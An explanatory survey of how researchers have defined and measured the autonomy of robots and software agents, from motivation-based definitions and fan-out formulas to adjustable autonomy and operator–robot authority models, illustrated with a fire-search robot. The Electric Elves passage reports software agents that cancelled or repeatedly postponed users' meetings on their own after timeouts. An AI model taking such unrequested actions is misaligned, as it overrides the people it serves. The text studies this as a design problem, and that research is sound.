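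Luck and colleagues define an agent very broadly as anything that serves a goal. If a person cuts a steak with a knife, the knife is that person's agent for cutting the steak. Such agents get their goals from other agents, which may have got theirs from others again. The chain has to begin somewhere, and Luck and colleagues hold that it begins with agents that create goals from motivations, which are lasting desires or preferences. Greed, for example, is a motivation because it describes no particular state of the world, and it might produce the goal of robbing a bank.

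Their framework defines each kind of thing by what it must have:

- An **object** has at least one capability.
- An **agent** is an object with at least one goal.
- An **autonomous agent** is an agent with at least one motivation.

Under this definition, an agent is either autonomous or not, and needing help doesn't make it less so. An author who has to persuade a colleague to help finish a paper is still pursuing their own goal. An autonomous agent can even set itself the goal of submitting to another's authority, as people do when they defer to an expert. It adopts its goals voluntarily, unlike a knife or a cup, which has no choice about the goals people give it.

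Whether a supervised machine can be autonomous on this view depends on what counts as a motivation. Luck and colleagues describe a motivation by its kind, its strength, and whether that strength is fixed. Suppose the fire-search robot has a motivation to find fires, with a fixed strength of 0.7, and another to conserve energy, with a strength equal to the fraction of the battery it has used. The robot acts on whichever motivation is stronger. It searches until it has used 70% of its battery, then selects "return to base" from a store of known goals and drives home. The robot is autonomous on this view because it generated that goal from a motivation.

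A robot with the rule "return to base when 30% of the battery is left" would do the same, but it is not autonomous under this definition because it has goals but no motivations. No operator could tell the two robots apart in this simple case. The difference would matter only if the first robot had more motivations and could weigh them against each other in situations its designers hadn't foreseen.

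Luck and colleagues don't require that an agent's motivations come from somewhere other than its designers, a test no existing robot would pass. They even recommend that designers control autonomous agents by choosing their motivations. They also count an agent as autonomous when it serves a goal it never accepted. In their example, a man knocks a colleague unconscious and uses him as a hat stand, and the victim is still an autonomous agent, in an obligatory relationship. By the same reasoning, a motivated robot stays autonomous when its operator can override it, and even while the operator steers it by joystick.

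The goal-generating view counts some supervised machines as autonomous, but it doesn't show how closely anyone supervises them. Luck and colleagues concede that independence from others is the more practical measure because it comes in degrees. They also advise extreme caution about any kind of autonomy in safety-critical work. A fire-search robot would be unsuitable, for example, if it agreed to look for fires only when this suited its own motivations.

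Sanchis objects that a definition of this kind applies to the whole agent. Other whole-agent definitions require control over one's actions and internal state, which even humans don't fully have. Sanchis proposes instead that an agent is autonomous with respect to one attribute, such as mobility, if it can choose nondeterministically between ways of using that attribute (so that the same inputs may lead to different choices) and can change its choice while running.

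To test the idea, Sanchis built a program that moved between computers on a network and collected the names of the users logged in at each. One part of the program chose a way of traveling by fixed rules. A second part then kept that choice, switched to random travel, or stopped the program, each with a set probability. Sanchis argues that the random element protects the agent from command by others. It does make the agent harder to control, but a fire-search robot that occasionally abandoned its route at random would be no better at governing itself, because chance would determine when it left the route.

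### Systems that produce themselves

Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007), in *Autonomy*, review how the word is used in artificial life, the study of life through simulations, robots and laboratory chemistry. They find that most uses share a concern with self-government, which researchers on human-machine teams later adopted as a criterion for teammates. Froese and colleagues divide the definitions into two classes. Behavioral autonomy concerns what a system does, such as working without human intervention, pursuing goals, or coping with change. Constitutive autonomy concerns how the system comes to exist and persist as a distinct thing.

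The constitutive definitions come from theoretical biology in the 1970s, above all from Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. Their central idea is autopoiesis, or self-production, in which a network of processes makes the components that keep the network going and thereby separates the system from its surroundings. Omicini (2018), in *Frontiers of Autonomous Systems*, gives the example of a living cell. Chemical reactions inside the cell build its boundary, and they can continue only because the boundary holds them together.

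Varela later widened the definition to cover systems that maintain their own identity without physically making their parts. Even so, no robot of the time was autonomous by the constitutive standard. The fire-search robot doesn't make its battery, wheels or casing, and its identity as one machine comes from the people who built it. It helps keep itself running by driving home to recharge, but someone else has to replace a broken wheel.

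Researchers disagree about whether constitutive autonomy has degrees. Varela held that a system is either autopoietic or not. Mark Bickhard defines an autonomous system as one that actively contributes to its own persistence, and accepts that these contributions vary in kind and degree. By Bickhard's definition, the robot might have a small degree of autonomy because it returns to its charger.

Froese and colleagues argue that behavioral definitions are so easy to satisfy that the word could become meaningless, and that the constitutive definition is more precise but applies mainly to living things. They propose treating the two as separate dimensions of autonomy. They conclude that artificial agents had become more autonomous in behavior, but that most researchers had ignored the constitutive dimension.

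The constitutive dimension also does not indicate how much control an operator has over a supervised agent. A search dog is constitutively autonomous even when it obeys every command, because its body produces and maintains itself. The fire-search robot does not produce and maintain itself, so it lacks this kind of autonomy even when its radio is dead and it is choosing its own way home.

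## Measuring the autonomy of unmanned vehicles, 2001 to 2020

From about 2001, engineers working on unmanned vehicles began to define autonomy by quantities they could time or score in the field. Defining it by whether a robot produces and maintains itself is of little use to someone deciding how many robots one operator can run or which of two vehicles to buy. The engineers' measures are based on two properties, independence (how little help the machine needs) and competence (how demanding a job it can do well).

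### Time without attention

Michael Goodrich, Dan Olsen and Jacob Crandall at Brigham Young University measured autonomy as a length of time. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), Olsen and Goodrich called robots that need no human at all an interesting but marginal goal. They wanted robots that save human attention, so they measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect tolerance, which is how long it keeps performing acceptably while the operator attends to something else.

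An experimenter finds a robot's neglect time by plotting a measure of its current performance, such as how fast it is approaching its target, against the time since the operator last attended to it. The curve usually falls because the robot eventually gets stuck or strays. The neglect time is how long the curve takes to drop below a minimum acceptable performance set by the experimenter. The curve drops almost vertically for a robot that a human steers by joystick and stays flat for one that needs no operator.

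Neglect time depends on the site as well as the robot. Olsen and Goodrich describe a simple robot that drives in a given compass direction until it meets a tree or a rock. Its neglect time stays the same if the terrain gets larger, but shortens if the obstacles are closer together.

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, give the formal definitions:

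- **Neglect time (NT)** is how long, on average, the operator can ignore the robot before its performance drops below the minimum.
- **Interaction time (IT)** is how long, on average, the operator must then work with the robot to bring it back to its best performance.
- **Fan-out** is the largest number of identical robots with separate jobs that one operator can run.

While one robot works alone, the operator has time to deal with NT/IT others. Adding the first robot gives

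fan-out = NT/IT + 1.

The fire-search robot works alone for 8 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, so its fan-out is 8/2 + 1 = 5. The operator can spend 2 minutes on each of five robots in turn and return to the first just as its 8 minutes run out. A robot also gets no attention when its radio link fails, so the 8 minutes are a rough guide to how long a failure it can withstand.

For a team of different robots, Crandall and colleagues require each robot's neglect time to be long enough for the operator to deal with all the others. Suppose the fire crew also has a camera drone that flies alone for 3 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention. One drone and two ground robots fail this test, because the ground robots take 4 minutes between them and the drone can fly alone for only 3. The test is stricter than it needs to be, because an operator could run all three by returning to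 the drone after each ground robot.

### Testing the predictions

Crandall and colleagues tested whether such measurements predict how well a team will do. Thirteen people first guided simulated robots to goals in unexplored mazes, while arithmetic problems and a second robot regularly distracted them. Under one method of control, the operator told the robot what to do at the next junction. Under the other, the operator marked a region of interest and the robot planned its own route. From the results, the researchers predicted how long each of the four possible teams of three robots would take to collect nine goals. Another 24 people then ran those teams.

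The predictions ranked the teams in almost the same order as the actual results, and the predicted times were close in simple mazes. In complex mazes, teams made up mostly of junction-controlled robots finished much sooner than predicted. Their operators had stationed the robots in different regions and waited for a goal to appear near one of them. The model could not represent this strategy because it was built on the assumption that no robot can do another's job. These results support using neglect tolerance to choose between teams, but they don't test fan-out, since every team had three robots.

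Olsen and Wood had tested it more directly in *Fan-out* (2004). They gave each participant 18 simulated robots, more than anyone could use, and counted how many were making progress at a time. Eight people competed for prize money in eight races each to find ten targets in a maze. All the robots had the same controls but dealt with obstacles differently.

Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time in advance, by placing a robot at random and timing it until it got stuck. These times were too long, because in actual use people redirected robots before they got stuck and gave only short-term goals to robots they didn't trust. So they used activity time instead, which runs from one command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. They divided activity time by fan-out to estimate the effort of interacting with a robot.

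| How the robot handles obstacles | Mean fan-out | Mean activity time | Interaction effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.46 | 4.36 | 3.06 |
| Bounces off and tries to get closer | 2.94 | 7.82 | 2.77 |
| Plans a way round those it can sense | 5.11 | 14.42 | 2.88 |

All three robots had the same controls, so the effort should be the same for each if fan-out depends only on activity time and interaction time. The differences in the last column were not statistically significant, which Olsen and Wood took as support for their equation.

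The support is weaker than it looks. The average number of active robots, or fan-out, multiplied by the length of the race equals the number of commands multiplied by the average activity time. Dividing activity time by fan-out therefore gives the average interval between commands, whatever the operator is doing in that interval. In the races, people gave commands at about the same rate whichever robots they had. This suggests that the operator and the controls determine that rate, but it doesn't show how long each interaction took.

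Two further competitions showed how much fan-out depends on things other than the robot's abilities. When Olsen and Wood reduced the screen resolution so that people had to scroll around the maze, the planning robots' fan-out fell from 5.11 to 3.97. When they changed the speed of the robots that stop at obstacles, the slowest had a fan-out of 2.54 and the fastest 0.89. A slower robot takes longer to reach an obstacle, so its operator can neglect it for longer, and it counts as more autonomous by this measure.

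### Robots that wait

The original formula assumes that the operator turns to each robot as soon as it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that a robot spends waiting (WT):

fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1.

If each fire-search robot waits 2 minutes on average, its fan-out falls from 5 to 8/(2 + 2) + 1 = 3.

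Cummings and Mitchell measured wait times in an experiment with 12 people, most of whom had military or piloting experience. Each person supervised four simulated aircraft on attack missions in two sessions, one with 7 events that required a change of plan and one with 13. The planning software had four versions, each used by three different people. The most automated version armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds, which corresponds to level 6 on the ten-level scale.

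Most of the waiting happened because the operator hadn't noticed that an aircraft needed help. These waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds when an aircraft queued while the operator dealt with another. Including waiting time lowered the predicted capacity by 36% for the most automated version and by as much as 67% for the others. Operators struggled most with a version that highlighted busy periods and recommended changes to the schedule. They became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the aircraft.

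With only three people per version, the percentages are rough. They also describe a change in a prediction, because nobody varied the number of aircraft to see how many an operator could handle.

The new formula counts all waiting as if it used up the operator's time. This is reasonable for inattention, which the experimenters recorded only when the operator was doing nothing else. It is less reasonable for queues, because an operator who keeps one robot waiting is busy with another. If five fire-search robots each queue for 2 minutes, the operator can still serve all five in a 12-minute cycle, but each robot works for 8 minutes in every 12 instead of 8 in every 10. Whether that makes five robots too many depends on how long a fire can wait.

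False alarms also take up the operator's attention. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, point out that the original model ignores them. If false alarms added a minute of interaction per robot in each cycle, the interaction time would be 3 minutes and the fan-out 8/3 + 1, or about 3.7, so the operator could run only three fire-search robots.

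Neglect tolerance mainly measures independence from the operator. The robot needs some competence to keep its performance above the acceptable minimum, but its job can be very easy, like that of a thermostat, which can go without attention for years. The measure also doesn't separate ability from permission. Suppose the fire-search robot's 8 minutes usually end because it has reached the unmapped area and must ask before going in. If the operator gave it standing permission to enter, its neglect time would rise even though its abilities hadn't changed.

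### Scoring the job as well as the independence

An agency that buys vehicles for many kinds of mission needs to know how difficult a job each vehicle can do alone. In 2002 Bruce Clough, of the US Air Force Research Laboratory, described a scale for unmanned aircraft called Autonomous Control Levels. It runs from 0, for a remotely piloted aircraft, to 10, for a fully autonomous one. An aircraft that carries out a stored mission is near the bottom, and groups of aircraft that coordinate among themselves are higher up.

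Clough didn't think autonomy required intelligence. According to *Framing the Concept of Autonomy in System Design* (Beernaert, Bayrak and colleagues, 2018), Clough considered a bacterium more autonomous than a toddler, although the toddler is much more intelligent. The comparison makes sense if autonomy is independence, because a toddler needs constant care. It fits Clough's scale less well, because a bacterium couldn't do most of what the higher levels require. The scale must therefore also measure competence.

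Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, criticize Autonomous Control Levels as very general and qualitative. They also class a cruise missile as automatic rather than autonomous because people made all its choices beforehand. Since the missile needs no operator after launch, any measure based on independence has to account for this example.

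A working group of US government practitioners developed a more detailed scheme called Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems, or ALFUS. Huang, Albus and colleagues explain that an autonomy level must account for the difficulty of the task and the environment as well as the amount of human interaction, so ALFUS has three axes: mission complexity, environmental complexity and human independence.

A briefing by NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, outlines the calculation. Assessors score individual metrics on each axis, combine them into a score for each task, and then weight the tasks to score the whole mission. The resulting scale runs from remote control, where the human does all the directing, to a machine that needs almost no human interaction on the most complex missions in extreme environments.

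The table lists invented scores out of 10 for three robots, with a total for each. A plain sum is the simplest way to combine the axes, and it shows the difficulty clearly.

| Robot | Mission complexity | Environmental complexity | Human independence | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire-search robot | 4 | 7 | 4 | 15 |
| Floor cleaner in an empty warehouse | 2 | 3 | 10 | 15 |
| Bomb-disposal robot under joystick control | 8 | 7 | 0 | 15 |

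Tessier and Dehais write that the final ALFUS score lacks semantics because it aggregates three scores for different things. A cleaning robot that works alone at an easy job could get the same total as a bomb-disposal robot that does a hard job but makes no decisions, and a buyer who saw only the total could not tell them apart.

The NIST briefing lists weights for the metrics, and dependencies between them, as factors in the calculation. This partly answers the objection, since assessors can give more weight to the axis they care about most. But the weights then determine the ranking. The cleaner beats the fire-search robot by 25 to 19 if human independence counts double, but loses by 19 to 17 if mission complexity does. Multiplying the three scores would at least put the joystick-controlled robot at zero, where the ALFUS scale places remote control, but assessors would still need a reason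 for treating a point on one axis as equal to a point on another.

A better defense of ALFUS is that it is more than a single number. roboticlab.eu's *Autonomy levels* describes it as a model for combining the results of different tests, not a test or metric. Someone who reads the three scores separately can see both that the cleaner is independent and that its job is easy. The problem arises only when someone combines them into a single total.

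In *Coming to Terms*, Newman (2020) rejects all such scales for aviation, arguing that "autonomous" is binary, meaning that a person or system either performs a task autonomously or has supervision. This definition is clear, but it puts the fire-search robot in the same class as a machine that needs steering at every turn, because both are supervised.

### Goals under uncertainties

In *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy* (2020), Panos Antsaklis, a control engineer at the University of Notre Dame, defined autonomy relative to two sets: the goals G that a system has to achieve, and the uncertainties U that it may face in itself and its surroundings. The system is autonomous for that pair of sets if it can reach all the goals without outside help, even when all the uncertainties are present. The definition does not refer to sensors, software or intelligence.

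Antsaklis compares "autonomous" with "optimal". An engineer who calls a design optimal has to say what it optimizes and under which constraints, because almost anything is optimal for some purpose. In the same way, a robot is autonomous only for particular goals in particular conditions. Uncertainty is essential to autonomy, because a designer who knew everything in advance could program every movement. A self-driving car needs much more autonomy than an airport train because, although both carry people from one place to another, the car also has to cope with pedestrians, weather and other drivers.

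Under this definition, the cruise missile could count as autonomous for the goal of reaching its target if it can correct for wind on the way. The definition would also make clear how limited this autonomy is, since the missile couldn't cope with a target that had moved.

If two systems achieve the same goals, but one can handle all the uncertainties that the other can and more, that system is more autonomous. For example, a cruise control that can handle steep hills is more autonomous than one that can handle only gentle slopes. A system is also more autonomous than another if it achieves additional goals under the same uncertainties.

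But these rules don't rank every pair. Suppose robot A can find fires despite smoke, darkness and blocked paths. Robot B can find fires and also close gas valves, but of these three conditions it can cope only with blocked paths. A handles more uncertainties but B achieves more goals, so neither robot's abilities include all of the other's. The set-based definition alone therefore doesn't determine which is more autonomous.

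Antsaklis doesn't stop there. To put different systems on a common scale, he assigns a measure to each set and multiplies them:

level of autonomy = measure of goals × measure of uncertainties.

The measure of goals should reflect their number, importance and complexity, and the measure of uncertainties should reflect their number, size and frequency. If every goal and uncertainty counts as 1, robot A, with one goal and three uncertainties, scores 1 × 3 = 3, and robot B, with two goals and one uncertainty, scores 2 × 1 = 2. If closing valves is important enough to count as 4, B scores (1 + 4) × 1 = 5, which is higher than A's score. As with ALFUS, someone has to choose the weights, and Antsaklis acknowledges that comparing systems with different goals is complex. The advantage of this approach is that the sets of goals and uncertainties can still be inspected after the multiplication.

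Antsaklis also offers a version based on outside help:

level of autonomy = measure of goals ÷ measure of interventions needed.

A smart thermostat that detects when people are home scores higher for autonomy than one they have to reset, because it keeps them equally comfortable with less intervention. Antsaklis assumes that a system's need for intervention is inversely proportional to the uncertainty it can handle, and therefore treats the two as equivalent measures of autonomy.

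This assumption often fails for a supervised robot. Suppose the operator starts requiring the fire-search robot to ask for approval twice per mission instead of once. If approvals count as needed interventions, the second formula halves the robot's level of autonomy. The first formula, which uses uncertainties, leaves it unchanged because the robot can still cope with the same smoke, darkness and blocked paths. The first formula therefore measures how well the robot can work alone, while the second also depends on what the operator lets it do without approval.

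### Independence and task complexity

Beernaert and colleagues, who study engineering design, made the division into two factors explicit. They define autonomy as a mode of operation in which a system carries out a complex task independently of humans and other systems. Their formula is

autonomy = I × (1 − e^(−C/λ)).

I is the system's independence, measured from 0 to 1 as the share of all interactions in the task that the system starts. Designers can weight the interactions by duration. C is the complexity of the task, and λ is a benchmark for the most complex task that current technology can complete. The exponential term rises from 0 towards 1 as the task becomes more complex. A system therefore needs both independence and a complex task to score highly, and no system can reach 1.

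Beernaert and colleagues' main example is a capsule coffee machine. Timing the interactions gives it an independence of 0.72, and they set C at 0.5 and λ at 1. Its autonomy at making coffee is then 0.72 × (1 − e^(−0.5)), or about 0.28. If the machine fetched its own capsules and cups, its autonomy would rise to 0.39. If it also chose a suitable coffee for each user, raising C to 1, its autonomy would be 0.62.

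The same formula gives a sensible answer for the thermostat. If the thermostat is completely independent and its task has a complexity of 0.1, its autonomy is only about 0.10, however many years it runs unattended. For the fire-search robot, suppose that everything it does in its 8 minutes alone counts as interaction it starts, and that the operator starts everything in the other 2 minutes. Its independence is then 0.8, which is also the share of the operator's time it leaves free. With a task complexity of 1, its autonomy is about 0.51.

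Task complexity, C, is the measure's weak point. Beernaert and colleagues would like to count the possible ways of carrying out a task, but they acknowledge that they have no suitable measure for the task's uncertainty and assign complexity by judgment instead. The benchmark, λ, rises as technology improves, so the autonomy score of an unchanged machine falls over time. In one of their examples, a system with an independence of 0.5 and a task complexity of 2.5 starts at 0.46 and drops to about 0.36 if λ doubles. This may reflect how people use the word, since few would now call a washing machine autonomous, but measurements from different decades can be compared only if they use the same benchmark.

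Counting who starts an interaction can also overstate the independence of a machine that needs help. When the fire-search robot asks for permission to enter the unmapped area, its request counts towards its independence, and only the operator's answer counts against it.

Task complexity does not measure competence either. Beernaert and colleagues assume that the system performs satisfactorily, and they warn that otherwise anyone could make a machine highly autonomous by giving it vast freedom and no outside help. Without that assumption, a robot that wandered through the unmapped area, chose freely among hundreds of routes and never found a fire could score close to 1, even though it would not be autonomous with respect to finding fires under Antsaklis's definition.

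## From adjustable autonomy to authority, 1997 to 2012

Control can pass between the robot and its operator during a mission, which a single score for the mission doesn't show. The fire-search robot may drive itself for several minutes, let the operator steer it past rubble by joystick, and then continue alone. From the late 1990s, researchers built robots and software agents that could handle such changes, and called the idea adjustable autonomy. They had to decide who could change an agent's autonomy, what would change, and when.

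### Who may change an agent's autonomy

In an early design from 1997, Kortenkamp and colleagues gave a robot models of the tasks that its operator could perform. The robot could then plan for both of them and ask the operator to take on particular tasks, as Mercier, Tessier and Dehais explain in *Détection et résolution de conflits d’autorité dans un système homme-robot*, a French article on authority conflicts. Other designs gave the initiative to different parties. Tessier and Dehais distinguish three arrangements:

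- **Adjustable autonomy**, in the narrow sense, means that only the operator may change the agent's autonomy.
- **Adaptive autonomy** means that only the agent may change it.
- **Mixed initiative** means that either may change it.

Under adjustable autonomy, the operator can anticipate trouble and step in, but a slow or mistaken operator makes the mission worse. An adaptive agent can react faster than a person, but the operator can't take over at will. If the fire-search robot were purely adaptive, its operator could answer a question about an entrance but could not take the joystick when the robot drove towards a hole. Mixed initiative lets either the operator or the robot change the robot's level of autonomy, and lets both act at the same time for different purposes.

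### Possible, permitted and obligatory actions

Mercier and colleagues summarize Bradshaw and colleagues (2003) as saying that an agent's role varies with the actions that are possible, permitted and obligatory for it, and with its initiative in taking them. The table applies the distinction to the fire-search robot.

| Action | Possible? | Permitted? | Obligatory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a detour on mapped ground | Yes | Yes | No |
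| Entering the unmapped area | Yes | Only with approval | No |
| Reporting a detour | Only while the radio link works | Yes | Yes |
| Returning on a low battery | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Putting out a fire | No | No | No |

The operator can make the robot more autonomous by giving it standing permission to enter the unmapped area. Permission would not help it put out a fire, because it carries no extinguisher. A failed radio link makes an obligatory action impossible. The robot acts without the operator both when it returns on a low battery and when it chooses between two detours, but it is less free in the first case because the return is obligatory.

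Mercier and colleagues object that an operator who governs an agent through permissions and obligations must write many rules, and that these rules may conflict. For example, one rule might require the fire-search robot to return when its battery is low, while another forbids it to leave a fire before the operator has seen the images.

### Deciding when to ask

An adaptive agent needs a way to decide when a question is worth interrupting its user. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, developed one for Electric Elves, an office system first described in 2000. Each member of a research group at the University of Southern California had a software agent called Friday, which rescheduled meetings, ordered meals and volunteered its user for presentations. The hardest judgment it regularly made was whether its user would reach a meeting on time.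 The user could usually judge this better than Friday but might not answer when asked.

In the first version, Friday learned from past examples which decisions to leave to its user. It then waited indefinitely for an answer, while the other people sat in the meeting room. Scerri and colleagues added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided alone. One Friday agent cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalized too far from its examples. Another cancelled the group's weekly meeting when the time ran out. A third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

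Scerri and colleagues concluded that the agent should plan a sequence of handovers instead of making a single choice between asking and acting. It might ask the user, postpone the meeting to gain time, ask again and finally decide alone. They compared such sequences by their expected utility, the average benefit after costs:

expected utility = ∫ P(t) × [Q(t) − W(t)] dt.

P(t) is the probability density of a decision at time t, Q(t) is the expected quality of that decision, and W(t) is the penalty for keeping everyone waiting until then. The formula needs extra terms when the agent postpones the meeting, because postponing reduces the penalty for waiting but adds a penalty of its own.

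A simplified example shows how the calculation would work for the fire-search robot at the edge of the unmapped area. Suppose the operator's choice of entrance is worth 10 and the robot's is worth 4, because the robot makes more mistakes. Each minute of waiting reduces the value by 1. The request has a 70% chance of getting through, and the answer then takes 2 minutes.

- If the robot decides at once, the expected utility is 4.
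- If it asks but decides alone after 3 minutes without an answer, the expected utility is 0.7 × (10 − 2) + 0.3 × (4 − 3) = 5.9.
- If it asks and waits forever, and an unanswered request ends in fire damage of 20, the expected utility is 0.7 × (10 − 2) − 0.3 × 20 = −0.4.

The robot should ask with a time limit. If the chance of getting through falls to 30%, asking this way is worth only 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.1, so the robot should decide at once. The worse radio link has made the robot more autonomous without changing its abilities or the operator's wishes.

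Friday used a Markov decision process, a model that lists the states an agent can be in, the actions it can take, and the probability and reward of each outcome. Standard algorithms then find the best action in every state. The model for one meeting had 2,800 states, which recorded details such as the time, the user's location and whether the user had replied. Friday could ask the user, wait, postpone or cancel the meeting, or announce whether the user would attend. Interrupting someone by phone carried a larger penalty than opening a window on their computer screen, and an infinite penalty ruled out a fourth postponement.

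The new version ran around the clock for months and made thousands of sensible decisions. Scerri and colleagues found that no single sequence suited every meeting, and that waiting only for the user was a poor choice in every case they calculated. Unexpectedly, Friday tended to be less autonomous, leaving more decisions to others, when the penalty for rescheduling was moderate than when it was very low or very high.

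Some users wanted more say over when Friday would ask them. Scerri and colleagues therefore let users forbid or require particular actions, so the agent adapted its autonomy within limits a person had set. They also assumed that any answer from a user would be correct, which may be reasonable when someone asks to postpone a meeting by 15 minutes but is riskier when an operator can't see the burning building.

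### Letting the operator interrupt

Friday's users could usually be sure of their own plans, but an operator who supervises several robots may not know that one of them is in trouble. Sellner, Heger and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University studied this problem in *Coordinated Multiagent Teams and Sliding Autonomy for Large-Scale Assembly* (2006). They preferred the term "sliding autonomy" to "adjustable autonomy" because "adjustable" suggested to them a level that someone sets before the task begins.

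Their three robots built a square from four beams and four connectors. One watched with cameras, one held the connectors still, and one carried the beams and inserted them. Most tasks had an action part and a monitoring part, and the system could assign each part to the operator or the software. A robot might insert a beam while the operator judged from the video whether it was fully in. When a robot lost sight of a marker, the operator might steer the camera while the software tried to detect the marker.

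The system asked for help when it expected the operator to be faster. It estimated the time for a robot's next attempt as

expected time = p × s + (1 − p) × (f + r),

where p is the probability of success, s the average time of a successful attempt, f the average time of a failed one, and r the expected time to finish after a failure. Suppose the operator needs 3 minutes for a task. A robot has a 60% chance of doing it in 1 minute, and a failed attempt takes 2 minutes. If the operator would take over after a failure, the expected time is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (2 + 3) = 2.6 minutes, so the robot tries first. If it fails and its chance of success drops to 30%, the estimate for another attempt is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (2 + 3) = 3.8 minutes, so it asks for help.

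Sellner and colleagues compared four ways of running the team: full autonomy, teleoperation, and two modes in between. In system-initiative mode, the operator could act only when the robots requested help. In mixed-initiative mode, the operator could also interrupt them. Success generally rose with human involvement, from 75% of attempts to add one side of the square under full autonomy to an average of 96% under teleoperation. Teleoperation took 729 to 911 seconds on average, depending on the operator, while the other three modes took 437 to 492 seconds.

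Only two people took part, and both worked on the project. Novices were still three times slower than experts after 14 hours of training. One participant did no better in system-initiative mode than the robots did alone. The comparison between the two sliding modes is also flawed, because the operator watched throughout in mixed-initiative mode, but in system-initiative mode the experimenters switched off the operator's screen and video between requests and gave the operator another task. Any difference between the modes could therefore come from how much attention the operator paid rather than from the right to interrupt.

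Operators rarely gave up control voluntarily, so the system usually requested it back after a time limit. When an operator did try to hand a task back, the system repeated its calculation and immediately returned it to the operator. *Human-Robot Teams for Large-Scale Assembly*, a 2007 paper from the same group by Simmons, Singh and colleagues, described the group's approach as letting authority "slide" between autonomy and human control.

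### Objections to fixed levels and an infallible operator

Stéphane Mercier, Catherine Tessier and Frédéric Dehais, who worked in Toulouse, wanted an agent to share control without moving between preset levels. In *Premières pistes pour l'autonomie adaptative sans niveaux* (2008), they argued that a designer who defines the levels in advance also fixes each party's role at each level. A small number of levels can't cover every situation in a mission, and switching between them causes its own problems.

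They also doubted that levels rank autonomy correctly. Suppose one robot can analyse a scene and choose its own targets, while another can only follow a route. If the first robot's wheel controller fails, it needs the operator at least as much as the simpler robot does, despite its skill at difficult decisions. The operator may also have to bypass those skills and control the motors directly.

Sellner and colleagues avoided fixed levels of autonomy by reassigning each task separately. Mercier and colleagues thought this approach neglected the mission as a whole, and that past success rates were a poor basis for assigning tasks where errors are unacceptable. They had similar doubts about Scerri's approach, which they described as giving agents the ability to learn. In *Authority management in human-robot systems* (Mercier, Tessier and Dehais, 2010), they warned that it is hard to validate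 how a learning agent will behave in unexpected situations. This criticism fits Friday's first version, which used learned rules, better than the later one, which calculated its choices from probabilities and explicit costs, though setting those costs is still a matter of judgment.

Mercier and colleagues' other main objection was that most designs treated the operator as an infallible last resort. They wanted the robot to compare each command with the plan, so that it could warn of a danger the operator had overlooked.

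### Why they chose authority

Mercier and colleagues replaced autonomy with authority because, in their view, autonomy concerns only the artificial agent. They wanted to describe the human and the machine in the same terms, including how each can fail. Castelfranchi's relational theory could already describe an operator as autonomous from a robot, so the contrast with earlier work is smaller than their reasoning implies. The main difference is that authority describes both parties' rights over the same thing, so that a gain for one can appear as a loss for the other.

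Resources are the things that agents have authority over. A resource may be physical, such as a sensor or the energy in a battery, or it may be information, a task, a goal or a safety constraint. The robot's planning software produces a list of tasks, with the conditions each task requires and the effects it has. Mercier and colleagues turn this list into a resource graph, a network whose arrows show which resources depend on which others.

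A robot's goal of reaching a waypoint depends on the task of navigation, which requires the robot's position, enough energy, control of the steering and a safe distance from obstacles. If the energy runs out, navigation fails, and so does the goal. The graph also records whether a task needs a resource only at the start or throughout, and whether several tasks can share the resource, as they can a position reading but not control of the steering.

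An agent X can have three rights over a resource, relative to another agent Y:

- **Access** allows X to use the resource to reach a goal.
- **Preemption** allows X to take the resource whenever it wants, even while Y is using it.
- **A control guarantee** means that Y can't take the resource from X once X has it.

An agent loses its control guarantee when the other agent has a right of preemption. The table shows how the robot's and the operator's rights over the steering combine.

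| Robot | Operator | Who can steer |
|---|---|---|
| No access | Preemption | Only the operator |
| Access | Preemption | The robot, until the operator wants to |
| Access | Access | Whoever has the steering, until they release it |
| Preemption | Preemption | Either, by taking it from the other |

The first two rows can also be reversed, with the robot in the stronger position, so there are six possible states. Mercier and colleagues call equal access a state of cooperation, because each agent has to wait for the other to finish. They call equal preemption a state of competition, in which the steering could pass back and forth indefinitely. They describe the three rights as successively stronger, but equal access doesn't fit this order, because both agents have a control guarantee and neither can preempt.

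Authority can differ for each resource and each pair of agents. An operator and two robots form three pairs, so five resources that all of them can use require 15 authority relations. These relations describe control more precisely than a single autonomy level for the whole robot. For example, the fire-search robot could keep exclusive control of its battery heater while the operator could take over the steering at any time.

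Authority describes a robot's rights precisely, but not its abilities. A robot with preemption over the steering has that right even if soot covers its cameras. Authority therefore specifies whom the robot is autonomous from, and about what, more exactly than earlier definitions did, but it can't replace a measure of what the robot can do alone, such as neglect tolerance.

### When both claim the steering

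In 2008, Mercier and colleagues described a ground robot that detects an obstacle and starts to drive round it. The operator, who can see further through the video camera, notices more obstacles on that side and takes manual control to go round the other way. Each decision is reasonable, but the robot can't carry out both.

The later model treats this as a conflict over a resource and distinguishes two kinds. In a preemption conflict, two users claim something they can't share. In a destruction conflict, a fault, a failed task or a broken constraint removes a resource that a task still needs. Mercier and colleagues represent both with Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places to show how a system's state changes. In these nets, a conflict is an arrangement of tokens that the system can reach but should not.

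In Mercier and colleagues' example, the robot is driving to a waypoint when the operator moves the joystick. The robot has access to the steering and the operator has preemption. The graph now shows two tasks that use the steering, the robot's navigation and the operator's, so there is a preemption conflict. The robot adds the operator's destination to the graph as a goal, although it doesn't know where that destination is.

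The authority controller, a program on the robot, then calls the planner to find a new plan that serves both goals without changing anyone's rights. In one solution, the operator drives, and the robot continues to the waypoint when the operator releases the joystick.

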